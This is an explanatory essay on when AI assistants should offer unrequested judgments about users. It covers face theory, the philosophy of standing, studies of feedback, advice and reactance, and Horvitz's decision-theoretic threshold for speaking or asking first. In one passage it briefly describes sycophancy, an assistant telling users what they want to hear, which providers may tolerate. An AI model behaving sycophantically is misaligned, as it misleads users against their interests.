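# When an AI assistant should volunteer judgments nobody asked for

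## What is an unrequested judgment?

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. People give them photographs, contracts, calendars and half-written messages, which often contain things the user did not ask about. For example, a photo of a wilting houseplant may also show an untidy kitchen. The assistant could mention the kitchen, and could also give an opinion of it. Friends, doctors and shop staff often face the same choice and have customs to guide them, but the customs for software are still forming.

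An *unrequested judgment* is an evaluative judgment about the user, their choices or their companions (partners, friends, relatives) that the user did not ask for, either explicitly or implicitly. Three distinctions clarify what this definition covers.

### Fact, request and occasion

An *evaluative judgment* rates something as good or bad, wise or unwise, attractive or unattractive. "This loan charges 11 per cent a year" is a fact, and "this loan is a bad deal" is an evaluative judgment. The line blurs in conversation, because people mention facts for a reason. Someone who tells a colleague "there's soup on your tie" has reported a fact, but the colleague will still gather that the tie looks bad. Remarks about character are even less likely to seem neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher T. M. Scanlon for the view that most people care about their moral selves,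 so judgments that touch them are not "mere descriptions". The distinction still matters, because a listener who hears only a fact can check it and decide what to make of it without being given the speaker's verdict.

Requests can be more or less explicit. A user who writes "is this letter any good?" has explicitly asked for a judgment. Almost anyone who asks an assistant to format a letter would also want to know if it is addressed to the wrong company. Telling them would answer an *implied request*, one that the user did not state but that a reader can reasonably infer from the task. Suppose the assistant also says that the letter's writer sounds desperate. If the letter is a job application, the remark arguably serves the purpose of the task. If it is a love letter, that argument is much weaker. Implied requests have no clear boundary, and many disagreements over whether a remark was intrusive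 are about what the task included.

The occasion also matters, since the same comment may be tolerable at the end of a reply but unwelcome as a notification. A comment added to a reply uses attention the user is already giving. A message that the assistant starts itself, such as a notification about how much the user has spent on clothes, requires new attention and reveals that the system was processing the user's affairs when nobody had asked it to. A system that offers help or opens a conversation without a prompt is called a *proactive agent*.

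Whether an unrequested judgment is a good idea is a separate question. A *warranted remark* is one that the user would want to hear if they knew the facts. The test keeps the user's own values and corrects only for missing information, so a remark that would be good for the user only by someone else's values does not pass. An assistant can err by making an unwarranted remark (a *false alarm*) or by staying silent when a remark was warranted (a *miss*). A remark's *speaking threshold* is the probability of being warranted above which making it is better than staying silent.

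### Three cases

Three invented cases will recur.

A user with a job interview later that day photographs a recipe and asks how long the dish takes. The photo also shows the user's body and a stain on the user's shirt.

*The boat loan.* A user asks for help filling in a loan form. The loan is for a boat.

A user asks for a birthday message for their partner. In earlier chats, the user mentioned that this partner reads the user's phone.

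The distinctions sort the possible remarks in each case, though not always cleanly. "Your shirt has a stain" states a fact but also implies an evaluation. If the user has mentioned the interview, one could argue that they implicitly asked for that remark, but a remark about the user's figure has nothing to do with cooking times. On the loan form, pointing out a missing digit in the income box is part of the task, but judging whether it is wise to own a boat is not. The birthday message is the hardest case to classify. "Your partner is controlling" judges a third person based on remarks from other conversations, and the request presupposes the relationship.

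### Face

Linguists explain why a correct remark can still hurt using the idea of *face*, the self-image that a person presents to others and wants them to respect. In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) used face to explain parallels in how speakers build polite sentences in three unrelated languages: Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in Mayan communities in Chiapas, Mexico, and English in the United States and England. eLanguages' *social interaction and face*, a university teaching page, traces the term to the sociologist Erving Goffman and compares it to the English phrases "saving face" and "losing face".

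Face has two sides. Positive face is the wish for other people's approval, and negative face is the wish to act without other people getting in the way. "That shirt looks awful" threatens positive face. "Don't buy the boat" threatens both, since it criticises a choice and also presses on it. The theory measures the weight of a threat as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition their culture considers the act. When W is small, people speak plainly. As W grows, they soften the remark, then hint at it, and when W is largest they say nothing.

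D, the social distance between speaker and hearer, has no obvious value for an assistant. A program that stores a year of someone's messages is close to that person in one sense and a stranger in another. R, the degree of imposition, is also hard to set because it varies by culture. Scholars of Chinese and of Polish have objected that the two-sided notion of face does not fit the societies they study, and an assistant that serves all these societies cannot adopt the manners of only one.

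### Standing

People also reject criticism they know is accurate, with some version of "who are you to say so?" They are challenging the critic's *standing*, which means being in a position, through one's role or relationship, to judge another person's affairs. Philosophers have developed this idea mainly for blame. They commonly propose four conditions: the critic is not a hypocrite, had no part in the wrong, has good grounds for believing the person did it, and is not meddling in someone else's business.

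The last of these, the business condition, bears most directly on assistants. Snedegar (2024), in *Meddlesome Blame and Negotiating Standing*, gives the example of a teenage son who snaps at his parent over a curfew. The boy deserves blame, but it would be meddling for a mere acquaintance of the parent to blame him. In a less clear case, your sister's husband is slightly unfair to her at Thanksgiving dinner in an argument about their daughter, and you and your sister are not especially close. Some readers will think you may rebuke him, and others will think it is between the two of them. Snedegar claims that such cases sometimes have no answer in advance. When the couple say "stay out of this", they may be setting a new boundary rather than pointing to an existing one, and they often have the right to set it.

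Snedegar also argues that meddling usually lies in attending to a matter or getting involved in it, rather than in finding out about it. A person can learn of something innocently and still have no business pursuing it, so an assistant may not discuss a user's body just because it appears in a recipe photo. Snedegar extends the argument from blame to advice and questions. Our interest in calling out wrongdoing seems stronger than our interest in making sure that others choose rationally, so if people may tell outsiders to keep out of their wrongdoing, they may surely tell them to keep out of their irrational choices. This argument favours the boat buyer, but it settles less about the birthday message, where the possible wrong is the partner's and the user is the one it harms. Snedegar notes that feminist writers have long criticised appeals to a private sphere for protecting abusers.

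Philosophers disagree about what a critic loses by lacking standing. Herstein (2017), in *Understanding Standing*, discusses Turkey's president, who condemned the use of chemical weapons in Syria while his own army was suspected of using them. The condemnation was right, and its target had overwhelming reasons to stop, yet the target could somehow discount the demand itself. *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter* defends the more deflationary view that standing doesn't matter for its own sake, and that arguing about it is useful because the argument improves everyone's understanding of the supposed wrong. If that is correct, "it's none of your business" mostly means "you don't know enough", and the complaint against an assistant should weaken as its information improves. The boat loan suggests that this view cannot be complete, because a user could accept that the assistant has every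 figure and still object to hearing its opinion of boats.

### Friend, coach, clerk

Standing depends heavily on who is talking. Duncan (2025) observes in *I Thought We Were Friends!* that friends may tell us hard truths and offer advice that would be out of place from an acquaintance. Duncan explains part of the difference by the scope of care. A tutor cares about a pupil's schoolwork, and about the pupil's confidence only as far as it affects the schoolwork, while a friend cares about how the person's life is going overall. In the three cases, a friend could raise the stain, the boat and, with some courage, the partner. An interview coach would mention the stain at once but has no standing to bring up the boat. A bank clerk should point out the missing digit on the form and perhaps a cheaper loan, but a question about the customer's marriage would be out of place.

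Friendship can also make a bad remark more hurtful. In Duncan's main example, Phelipé has newly resolved to put his studies first but is thinking of going to a party the night before a test. His friend Alex lists the times he has lacked self-control and predicts that he will fail again. Alex has good reasons and the matter is his business, yet something seems off. Duncan tries to explain this by the care, vulnerability and trust between friends. We give our friends' opinions of us extra weight, and friends may owe each other the benefit of the doubt. Even so, people tend to give more unrequested advice to those they are closer to. *Relationship closeness predicts unsolicited advice giving in supportive interactions* reports this result from two studies, one of undergraduates and one of the general public. According to the paper, such advice can harm both the recipient and the relationship.

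Psychologists have tried to measure these expectations. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes relationships by four functions: care (help according to need), transaction (fair exchange), hierarchy (unequal authority) and mating. People think each kind of relationship should serve some of these functions and not others, and this profile makes up its *relational norms*. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) summarises American data in which sibling relationships score high on care and low on transaction and hierarchy. The profiles were better than genetic relatedness or social closeness at predicting how wrong people would find a given act. They record what people expect, which may differ from what people should expect.

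To show that roles matter for machines too, Earp and colleagues imagine a person who tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed. The chatbot changes the subject and suggests other resources. This looks like a fault in a wellness app but a sensible limit in a maths tutor. No single role covers a general-purpose assistant, because it can be a maths tutor at one moment and something closer to a confidant at another, often in the same conversation.

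People also don't simply expect from an AI what they expect from a human. In Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues' *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, 432 American adults rated seven relationships, including close friends, teacher and student, and supervisor and assistant. Depending on the condition, each pair was either two humans or a human and a superintelligent AI. Participants often resisted applying norms of care to the AI versions. In nearly every relationship, they also wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI, even when the human was the student and the AI the teacher. People usually accept unrequested criticism because of the critic's affection or authority, and this evidence suggests that an AI has a weak claim to either. However, participants were imagining a world ten years ahead, and someone who talks to an assistant every evening may feel differently.

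Studies of users show that those feelings are mixed. Participants in *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026), a long-running study of exercise, valued AI partners for steady encouragement and saw the relationship as one-sided. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), one man admitted to "automatically treating ChatGPT as a person", and a woman placed it "in-between" a tool and a human. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), whose participants had closer ties to their AI companions, describes such relationships as existing in a "normative vacuum", with no established conventions about what is appropriate. *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (2025) proposes that an AI agent engage positively only with users who follow the norms of decent relationships, which would involve a good deal of judgment. Developers have begun to write their own rules, and OpenAI has published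 one on unprompted personal comments.

### What is different about an assistant

Even with an agreed role, an assistant would differ from a friend because it receives details that nobody meant to show it. A friend in the kitchen also sees the stain, but the user knows the friend is there and has some idea of where the friend is looking. A user photographing a recipe is thinking about the recipe and may not notice what else is in the photo.

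The assistant may also store what it receives. *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* describes a shift from single tasks to engagements that build up over months or years. The birthday message would raise no question if the assistant had not stored earlier conversations. According to *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026), people who know they are talking to an AI still come to expect commitment from it when it remembers what they have disclosed and addresses them personally. If the assistant has stored the story of the phone and writes a cheerful birthday verse anyway, a user with that expectation could feel that it failed to listen, though another user would experience any mention of the phone as surveillance.

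An assistant has only the user's account, which the user may have typed in the middle of a quarrel. A friend has probably met the partner, or can ask someone who has, but an assistant cannot easily find out whether the partner reads the phone in secret or the couple share a passcode by agreement. The assistant therefore has weaker grounds for any verdict on the partner, and good grounds are one of the usual conditions of standing.

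Every exchange with an assistant also involves a third party, the company that provides the assistant. Earp and colleagues call relationships with AI "layered" because this company generally decides how the system reacts, whether in a friendly, professional or flirtatious way, and can change this overnight. After one update, the companion app Replika stopped returning its users' sexual advances. Providers also benefit from continued use, which gives them a reason to avoid unwelcome truths and to tolerate *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A user can try to work out with an assistant which subjects are open, as two friends can, but only within limits that the provider sets.

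Those limits apply across millions of conversations at once, because an assistant follows the same policy in all of them. A tactless friend damages one friendship, notices the silence that follows, and is only one of several friends, some of whom are gentler. Suppose an assistant comments on stains in a million photos a day and mistakes a fabric pattern for a stain in two per cent of them. It would tell 20,000 people a day, some of them on their way to an interview, that a clean shirt is dirty. A policy of never mentioning stains would apply just as widely, and most of the people it let down would never find out that the assistant could have told them.

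## What happens when people speak up, and when they keep quiet?

Failures to speak up are hard to study because the people who needed to hear something rarely find out. Psychologists have had to stage situations that call for speaking up to count how often people say nothing, and their results suggest that people stay quiet too often. Other researchers have studied what happens after someone speaks up, and many of their results are discouraging. Feedback sometimes makes people perform worse, and advice sometimes makes them do the opposite of what was advised. Most of this research is about people talking to each other, though one recent pair of experiments tested unrequested help from AI.

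### A mark on the researcher's face

*Just Letting You Know* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022) begins with a field study on a university campus. A researcher wore a line of red marker across her nose on the first day, a smudge of chocolate on the second, and a smear of pink lipstick on the third. She asked each participant several questions in person, so that they had to look at her, and then handed them a written survey. Of the 212 participants, 155 reported noticing the mark, and four of those (2.6 per cent) had told her. The other 57 said they hadn't noticed, which the researchers doubted because the marks were so obvious.

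In the survey, the silent participants explained why they had kept quiet. About 37 per cent of their comments were about themselves (they didn't want to seem rude or judgmental) and 40 per cent were about the researcher (they didn't want to embarrass her). Only 3 per cent mentioned that the remark might have helped her. Participants also guessed how much a person in her position would want to know, and the average guess was 5.73 on a scale from 1 to 10, close to the midpoint. On the whole, then, they were not sure she wanted to be told. The field study did not measure what people with marks on their faces want, so it could not show whether the participants had guessed wrong.

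Five experiments with 1,984 participants filled that gap. In each, some people were givers, who could point out a problem, and others were receivers, who had the problem. Givers estimated how much the receiver would want to hear about it, and receivers rated how much they wanted to.

| Experiment | Participants | Givers' estimate | Receivers' own rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined incidents at work | 721 | 6.16 | 7.66 |
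| 2. Remembered incidents | 398 | 5.43 | 7.28 |
| 3. Live feedback between friends, roommates or partners | 100 | 5.18 | 6.98 |
| 4. Remembered incidents in which nobody spoke | 561 | 4.21 | 7.80 |
| 5. Live feedback in a speech contest | 204 | 5.24 | 7.25 |

The ratings run from 0 to 10, except in the speech contest, where they start at 1. The figure for givers in Experiment 4 covers only those who received no special instructions.

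The first experiment used ten incidents, including sweat stains on a shirt. Givers underestimated how much receivers wanted to be told in eight of them and were roughly right about the other two, food in the teeth and ripped trousers. They did worst when more was at stake. Receivers wanted to know about problems such as repeated errors in a report or rude emails about as much as they did about stains and rips, but givers' estimates fell from 6.97 for stains and rips to 5.34 for the more serious problems. People who imagined a close friend misjudged the wish to be told about as badly as those who imagined a stranger.

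These misjudgments seem to be linked to keeping quiet. In the second experiment, givers who had kept quiet rated the other person's wish to know at 4.40, while those who had spoken up rated it at 5.96. Receivers' own wish to know was about the same whether or not anyone had told them. But all the participants were recalling past events, and someone who said nothing has a motive to remember that the remark would have been unwelcome.

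### Why people keep quiet

Givers might convince themselves that a remark is unwanted because they dread making it, or they might fail to consider what the information is worth to the other person. Abi-Esber and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in their fourth experiment. One group of givers imagined that somebody else delivered the feedback, which spared them the awkwardness. Another group imagined having made the mistake themselves. Removing the awkwardness raised the average estimate of how much receivers wanted the feedback from 4.21 to 5.06, and taking the receiver's place raised it to 5.75. The receivers' own rating was 7.80, so the first change closed about a quarter of the gap and the second a little over two-fifths.

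The other experiments also favour the second explanation. Givers underrated the value of the feedback every time, but they overestimated the receiver's discomfort in some experiments and underestimated it in another. If most misses come from misjudging a remark's value to the person who hears it, an AI assistant can make the same mistake, even though it has no reputation for tact to protect.

The speech contest tested whether feedback helped. Students worked in pairs. One gave a practice speech, the partner commented on it, and the speaker then gave a final version. The best speech in the study won a $50 gift card. In the 88 pairs with usable recordings, speakers improved more when they heard more constructive comments, meaning specific suggestions for improvement (a correlation of 0.23). The number of comments that praised or criticised had no reliable link with improvement. However, weaker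 practice speeches attracted more suggestions and also had more room to improve, so the suggestions may have helped less than the correlation implies.

One smaller result bears on the difference between facts and evaluative judgments. Comments that pointed something out without calling it good or bad had the strongest link with improvement, at 0.30. This result may not hold up, because the researchers added the category after planning their analysis, and the average speaker heard less than one such comment.

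### When feedback lowers performance

The speech contest results are fairly encouraging about feedback, but a much larger body of evidence is less so. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, pooled 607 effect sizes from earlier studies, covering 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but lowered it in more than a third of cases.

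In a later summary of the work, Kluger and DeNisi report that news of success and news of failure did not differ in their average effects. The difference between praise and criticism therefore does not explain why feedback sometimes did harm, and neither does chance variation between samples.

A person doing a task can attend to its details, to the goal of getting it done, or to what the result means for them as a person. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works less well as it moves attention away from the task and towards the self. "The third paragraph repeats the first" directs a writer's attention to the third paragraph, while "you're a careless writer" draws it to their own ability. "You're a brilliant writer" does the same, which would explain why praise isn't reliably safer. Kluger and DeNisi called the theory preliminary. They devised it to explain a puzzling set of results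 and tested it by comparing studies within that same set, so it has weaker support than the finding that prompted it.

The meta-analysis covered feedback on how well people were doing a task, whether or not they had asked for it. It is therefore better evidence about what a remark should draw attention to than about whether to offer one unasked. In the recipe photo example, "there's a stain near your collar" draws attention to the shirt, while "you look a mess" draws it to the user.

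### Advice that pushes people the other way

Advice about a choice carries a different risk, because the listener may feel that the adviser is trying to choose for them. The psychologist Jack Brehm called the urge to resist, or to do the opposite, when one's freedom to choose seems threatened *reactance*. In one of his examples, Mr Smith usually plays golf on Sunday afternoons but sometimes potters in his workshop. One Sunday Mrs Smith tells him he has to play golf because she needs him out of the house. The workshop immediately becomes more appealing, although he would probably have chosen golf.

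In *Reactance to Recommendations*, Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) looked for the same effect in unrequested product advice. They showed 130 students four recipes for a granola bar, which differed mainly in taste and calories. Recipe C had a better taste score than recipe B and far fewer calories. Recipe A had even fewer calories but tasted worse than C. After considering the recipes, the students read a recommendation for or against either B or C, which came from a health and fitness magazine or from an ordinary shopper at a taste test.

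When the magazine recommended C, 70.6 per cent of the students chose it, compared with 92.9 per cent when the magazine advised against it. The second group was also much less satisfied with the decision (4.74 compared with 8.78 on a ten-point scale) and found it harder to make. The shopper's opinion made no significant difference. Fitzsimons and Lehmann had predicted this, reasoning that people pay more attention to a credible source and so feel more pressure from it.

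The apparently large effect comes from eight small groups of only about 16 students each, and the 92.9 per cent is 13 people out of 14. When the students could take three bars, the difference in the average number of C bars they took (2.71 against 2.12) was only just statistically significant. The experiment also had no group that chose without any recommendation, so some of the difference may come from students who wanted C less because a magazine had praised it.

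It also matters that the magazine's advice was bad, or at least looked bad. Students could see for themselves that C was a strong option, and the magazine gave no reason to avoid it. The boat buyer's situation may differ, because an assistant that points out an overlooked cost tells the buyer something new, while the students learned nothing. Expert advice can persuade people in other settings. Fitzsimons and Lehmann cite a study of a breast cancer prevention trial, in which patients whose doctors had advised them to enrol were 13 times more likely to take part. Those patients may have had no settled view to defend, and doctors may have advised the ones who already seemed willing.

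*Pushing Reactance Theory* used a web experiment with 955 people to examine the order of events in reactance to advice. According to the theory, the listener first perceives a threat to their freedom, then responds with anger and counterarguments. The data fitted this order better than the alternatives. If the order is right, the pressure that advice seems to apply matters as well as its correctness. "Don't buy the boat" and "the repayments come to more than your rent" might rest on the same calculation, but only the first tells the buyer what to do.

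### Does it matter whether anyone asked?

None of this isolates the effect of the request itself. *Advise with Permission?* (Van Swol, MacGeorge and Prahl, 2017) came closer by comparing advice that people had agreed to hear with volunteered advice. In the first study, permission made people significantly more willing to use the advice only when the task was highly personal. The second study, with non-student participants, found stronger differences in favour of permission. It also tested whether people responded less well to advice when the adviser addressed them as "you", which can sound accusatory, and found no consistent effect.

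People can also want advice without asking for it. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* treated asking and wanting separately, in a survey of recent conversations and a study of imagined ones. Advice had better outcomes when the recipient had wanted advice. People who hadn't asked for the advice they received rated it as less useful and were less likely to act on it than people who had asked, but the effect of asking depended on how receptive they already were. Someone who forgets to ask is therefore in a different position from someone who has decided not to, but in both cases the assistant receives a message with no request for advice.

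People may be cool toward unrequested advice partly because they suspect the adviser's motives. SPSP, a professional society of social psychologists, says employees tend to see such advice as self-serving and so tend not to use it. A user could easily suspect the same of an assistant. If it calls the boat loan a bad deal and then names a better lender, the user may wonder whether the lender paid for the mention.

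### Unrequested help from a machine

A program has no status to gain over a colleague, so its help might seem less threatening than a person's. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this on full-time workers in the United States. In the first, 761 people imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Half imagined asking for help, and the other half imagined the message "Hey, let me help you with this" popping up. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much the helper threatened their sense of competence (one item read "makes me question my competence") and how willing they would be to accept the help.

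The second experiment gave 571 people an AI add-on for PowerPoint. Some imagined asking it for help. For others, it either offered help and waited for an answer or went ahead and produced a draft.

| Helper and occasion | Threat to self | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
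| PowerPoint add-on, requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PowerPoint add-on, offers and waits | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PowerPoint add-on, produces a draft | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help, whether it came from Taylor, the colleague, or from ChatGPT. When the help was unrequested, the small difference between Taylor and ChatGPT was not statistically significant. When people had asked for help, it was more threatening from ChatGPT than from Taylor. Harari and Amir attribute this to reciprocity, because help is easier to accept from a colleague who can ask for a favour in return. They did not test this explanation directly.

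Unrequested help from a machine is more threatening than requested help, but the difference is small. Harari and Amir found that whether the help was requested accounted for roughly 7 per cent of the variation in threat when the helper was a colleague, and less than 1 per cent when it was ChatGPT. Every average for threat was below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant disagreed that the helper was threatening. People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help and expected less from the technology. This last finding is weaker evidence about causes, because the kind of help was assigned at random but how threatened people felt could not be.

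The results are limited as evidence about judgments because none of the messages criticised the user's work. Participants had to infer an insult from an offer of help. An assistant that called the draft weak would presumably do more damage, but neither experiment included one.

Asking first did not reduce the threat in these experiments, which seems to contradict *Advise with Permission?* But the add-on's offer was a poor example of asking first. It said "let me help you with this" and told the user to upload the data before asking whether to proceed. By then, a sensitive user had already heard that they seemed to need help. A message that asked before implying anything might do better, but Harari and Amir's results are a reason not to assume that phrasing a remark as a question makes it harmless.

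People may mind an assistant's unrequested opinions more when it has greater expertise, even if they have less reason to. Harari and Amir cite earlier work in which unrequested help threatened people more when the helper had higher status. They also cite a 2024 study by Diebel and colleagues in which proactive AI lowered users' confidence in their own competence, particularly when the AI showed a lot of knowledge. These findings and the health magazine's effect on the granola bars count against the idea that people will mind an assistant's opinions less as it becomes better informed.

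### Do the findings conflict?

People apparently want more feedback than they get, yet they often respond badly to feedback and advice. These findings conflict largely because the studies chose different cases. Abi-Esber and colleagues deliberately studied problems that the receiver could fix, did not know about and would benefit from fixing, so remarks about them were nearly certain to be warranted. Their experiments show that people leave many such remarks unmade, but not what share of all the remarks a person might make would be welcome. In the granola experiment, students were already leaning towards a choice and had the relevant facts in front of them. The meta-analysis suggests that feedback does worst when it turns people's attention to themselves.

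On this reading, the stain belongs with the silence studies. A comment on the user's body shape, a subject that has its own research, belongs with the studies of harm. The boat loan could belong with either group. If the buyer hasn't noticed a fee, they are like the colleague who doesn't know about the typo, but if they have read all the numbers and still want the boat, they are more like the student who has already picked recipe C.

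The sorting isn't perfect, because the subject of a remark evidently doesn't settle whether the listener will take it personally. In the third experiment, people who knew each other well gave feedback on things like "being too private", "not exercising enough" and being more open-minded. Those subjects are clearly about the self, yet 86 per cent of receivers said they would choose to hear the feedback, while only 48 per cent of givers would choose to give it. Harari and Amir found the reverse. An offer of help with slides, which is clearly about a task, still made people feel slightly less competent.

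Part of the remaining conflict is only apparent, because the researchers measured different things. In the imagined incidents at work, receivers expected to feel moderately uncomfortable (5.04 out of 10) and still wanted to know. A person can find a remark threatening and still be glad to hear it, so ratings of threat and desire may both be accurate for the same remark. This doesn't account for the results of the meta-analysis, which measured performance, or the granola bar study, in which the students' choices changed.

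Unlike ordinary listeners, the receivers also knew there was feedback to hear. In the third experiment, they learned its topic before rating how much they wanted it, and anyone who discovers that a friend has views on their driving will probably want to hear them. These ratings are reasonable evidence of whether a remark is warranted, since the test is what people would want if they knew the facts. They are weaker evidence of how a remark feels when it comes without notice, such as in the middle of a question about cooking times.

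Receivers didn't seem to regret hearing the feedback, at least in the short run. In the speech contest, they valued it slightly more afterwards than they had expected to. Among friends and partners, the average rating of its value fell from 7.09 before the conversation to 6.61 after it, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Abi-Esber and colleagues describe it as a slight rise, which contradicts the averages they report. Receivers gave both ratings in the same session, so the ratings can't show how they felt a week later.

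These studies apply least to the birthday message, because none of them tested telling a participant that their partner was controlling. Abi-Esber and colleagues studied feedback about the receiver's own appearance, behaviour or work, Fitzsimons and Lehmann studied advice about a granola bar, and Harari and Amir studied help with a presentation.

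## When is a remark worth the interruption?

A speaker deciding whether to make a remark needs to consider how much it could help or hurt, as well as how many people would want to hear it. A remark that nine people in ten would welcome may still be a mistake if it badly hurts the tenth, and one that only one in five would welcome may be worth making if it saves that person's job interview. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, combines the chances and the stakes in one rule. By the 1990s, software designers were applying it to computer assistants, typically to decide whether to open someone's calendar.

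### The speaking threshold

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz applied the rule to LookOut, an add-on to the email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want to check their calendar or schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in a draft appointment without asking.

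Horvitz compared four outcomes to decide whether a system should act. The user either wants the service or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The system should act when the average utility of acting, weighted by how likely the user is to want the service, is higher than that of doing nothing.

Only the differences between these utilities matter, so two numbers can replace the four. Let B be the benefit of a wanted remark, compared with never hearing it, and let C be the cost of an unwanted remark, compared with being left in peace. "Wanted" here means warranted. If p is the probability that the remark is wanted, silence scores zero and speaking has an expected value of

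pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when p(B + C) is greater than C, so the assistant should speak when

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the speaking threshold, which can vary widely between remarks, as in these two examples with invented numbers. For the stain on the shirt, let B be 20, because the user can still change before the interview, and let C be 2, because an unneeded mention takes a moment's attention and may embarrass the user. The threshold is 2/22, or about 0.09. For a comment on the user's body weight, let B be 1, because people generally know roughly what they weigh, and let C be 9, which gives a threshold of 0.9. If the assistant thinks each remark is 60 per cent likely to be wanted, the expected value of mentioning the stain is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 2 = 11.2, and the expected value of mentioning the weight is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.

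C is an average, so a value of 9 could mean that everyone who doesn't want the comment loses about 9 points. It could also mean that 95 in 100 of them lose 2 points and the other five, who may have a history of eating disorders, lose 142. An assistant that can't tell these people apart has to use the average. If it learns that a user is one of the five, the threshold for that user rises above 0.99.

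The rule may also help explain why so few people mentioned the mark on the researcher's face. Being unsure whether she wanted to know was a poor reason to keep quiet about something that was so little trouble to mention. But someone who sets B at 2 instead of 20 has a threshold of 0.5 and will wait for much better evidence before speaking.

Horvitz pointed out that the threshold for offering help changes with the situation. It rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted offer is more disruptive then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because missing a chance to help does more harm. An interview in half an hour pushes the threshold in both directions, but having a clean shirt for it probably matters more than avoiding the distraction.

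An uncertain system can also offer less specific help. When LookOut could not work out which day an email referred to, it showed the user the whole week. An assistant that cannot tell a stain from a fabric pattern could say "there's a dark patch near the collar", which is true either way and lets the user check.

### What asking first costs

LookOut's middle option, asking the user, corresponds to asking permission first. Suppose the question costs k in time and attention whatever the answer, and suppose people say yes exactly when the remark is wanted. Asking then has an expected value of pB − k. It beats silence when

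p > k/B

Speaking straight away saves k but risks C, so it beats asking only when

p > 1 − k/C

If B and C are both 10 and k is 1, asking is the best choice when p is between 0.1 and 0.9. At p = 0.5, speaking and silence both have an average value of 0, while asking has an average value of 4. The results for the other two remarks are different at the same k.

| Remark | B | C | Threshold if asking isn't possible | Asking is best when p is |
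|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain on a shirt | 20 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Equal benefit and cost | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Body weight | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | never |

Asking first is never best for a comment about body weight, because the question does as much harm as the comment could do good. In general, asking is worth considering only if k is less than BC/(B + C). For the stain that limit is about 1.8, but asking "may I mention something about your shirt?" probably takes as much attention as hearing "there's a stain on your shirt", so the assistant may as well just mention it.

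*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for smart glasses that volunteers information such as bus arrival times and discounts. Users compared it with rival systems, some of which often asked whether the user needed help. Users tended to find these questions needlessly interruptive and preferred to get the information straight away.

The calculation has a more serious flaw when the remark is about a person. Asking "May I say something about your partner?" already conveys most of the judgment, since hardly anyone would expect a compliment to follow. A user who would rather not know has now heard the gist, and if they say no, they are left to imagine the rest. The question therefore does them nearly as much harm as the remark would.

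Horvitz's framework can represent this because it gives the question one utility when the user wants the service and another when they don't. If B and C stay at 10, and the question subtracts 1 point when the remark is wanted but 9 when it isn't, asking is worth 9p − 9(1 − p). That is positive only when p is above 0.5, where speaking is worth more. The wide range of p in which asking was best is gone, so the assistant again chooses between speaking and silence.

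One way to keep the question from revealing what the assistant has noticed is to ask every new user whether they want comments on things outside the task. Users then can't infer anything about their own partner from being asked. But everyone has to answer the question, and a general yes given in the first week is weak evidence that someone wants to hear about their relationship in the tenth month.

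The calculation also assumes that people can tell from the question whether they would want the remark. Someone filling in the boat loan form may decline "a comment on the loan" because they expect a lecture about boats, even though the assistant has noticed a fee they would want to know about. The assistant could make the question more specific by mentioning the fee, but they would then hear the remark before agreeing to it.

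### Choosing the moment

C depends on the remark's timing as well as its subject. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) gives an extreme example. An air traffic controller interrupted an airline crew in Detroit during their preflight checklist. The crew never went back to the list, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

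McFarlane tested four ways of timing interruptions on 36 volunteers. They played a video game in which stretcher-bearers catch diplomats jumping from an embassy, and the game could not be paused. From time to time they also had to match coloured shapes, which covered the game while they did so. The shapes arrived in one of four ways:

- *Immediate:* the shapes appeared at once, whatever was happening in the game.
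- *Negotiated:* a brief flash announced them, and the player decided when to switch.
- *Mediated:* the software held them back until few diplomats were in the air.
- *Scheduled:* they appeared every 25 seconds.

Players caught the diplomats most reliably with the negotiated method, which let them put off matching the shapes. However, they matched the shapes later and left more of them undone. Immediate interruptions got the shapes matched soonest, but players made more mistakes at the keyboard. McFarlane concluded that negotiation is the best method overall, except where small delays matter, in which case immediate interruption is better.

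An assistant could negotiate by ending its reply with a short line, such as "I also noticed something in the photo", which the user can follow up or ignore. This would have the same weakness as in the game. A user rushing to an interview may never ask, so the assistant should use the immediate method for the stain. McFarlane also cites a 1995 study by Katz in which people sometimes preferred an immediate interruption because negotiating over it wasn't worth the trouble.

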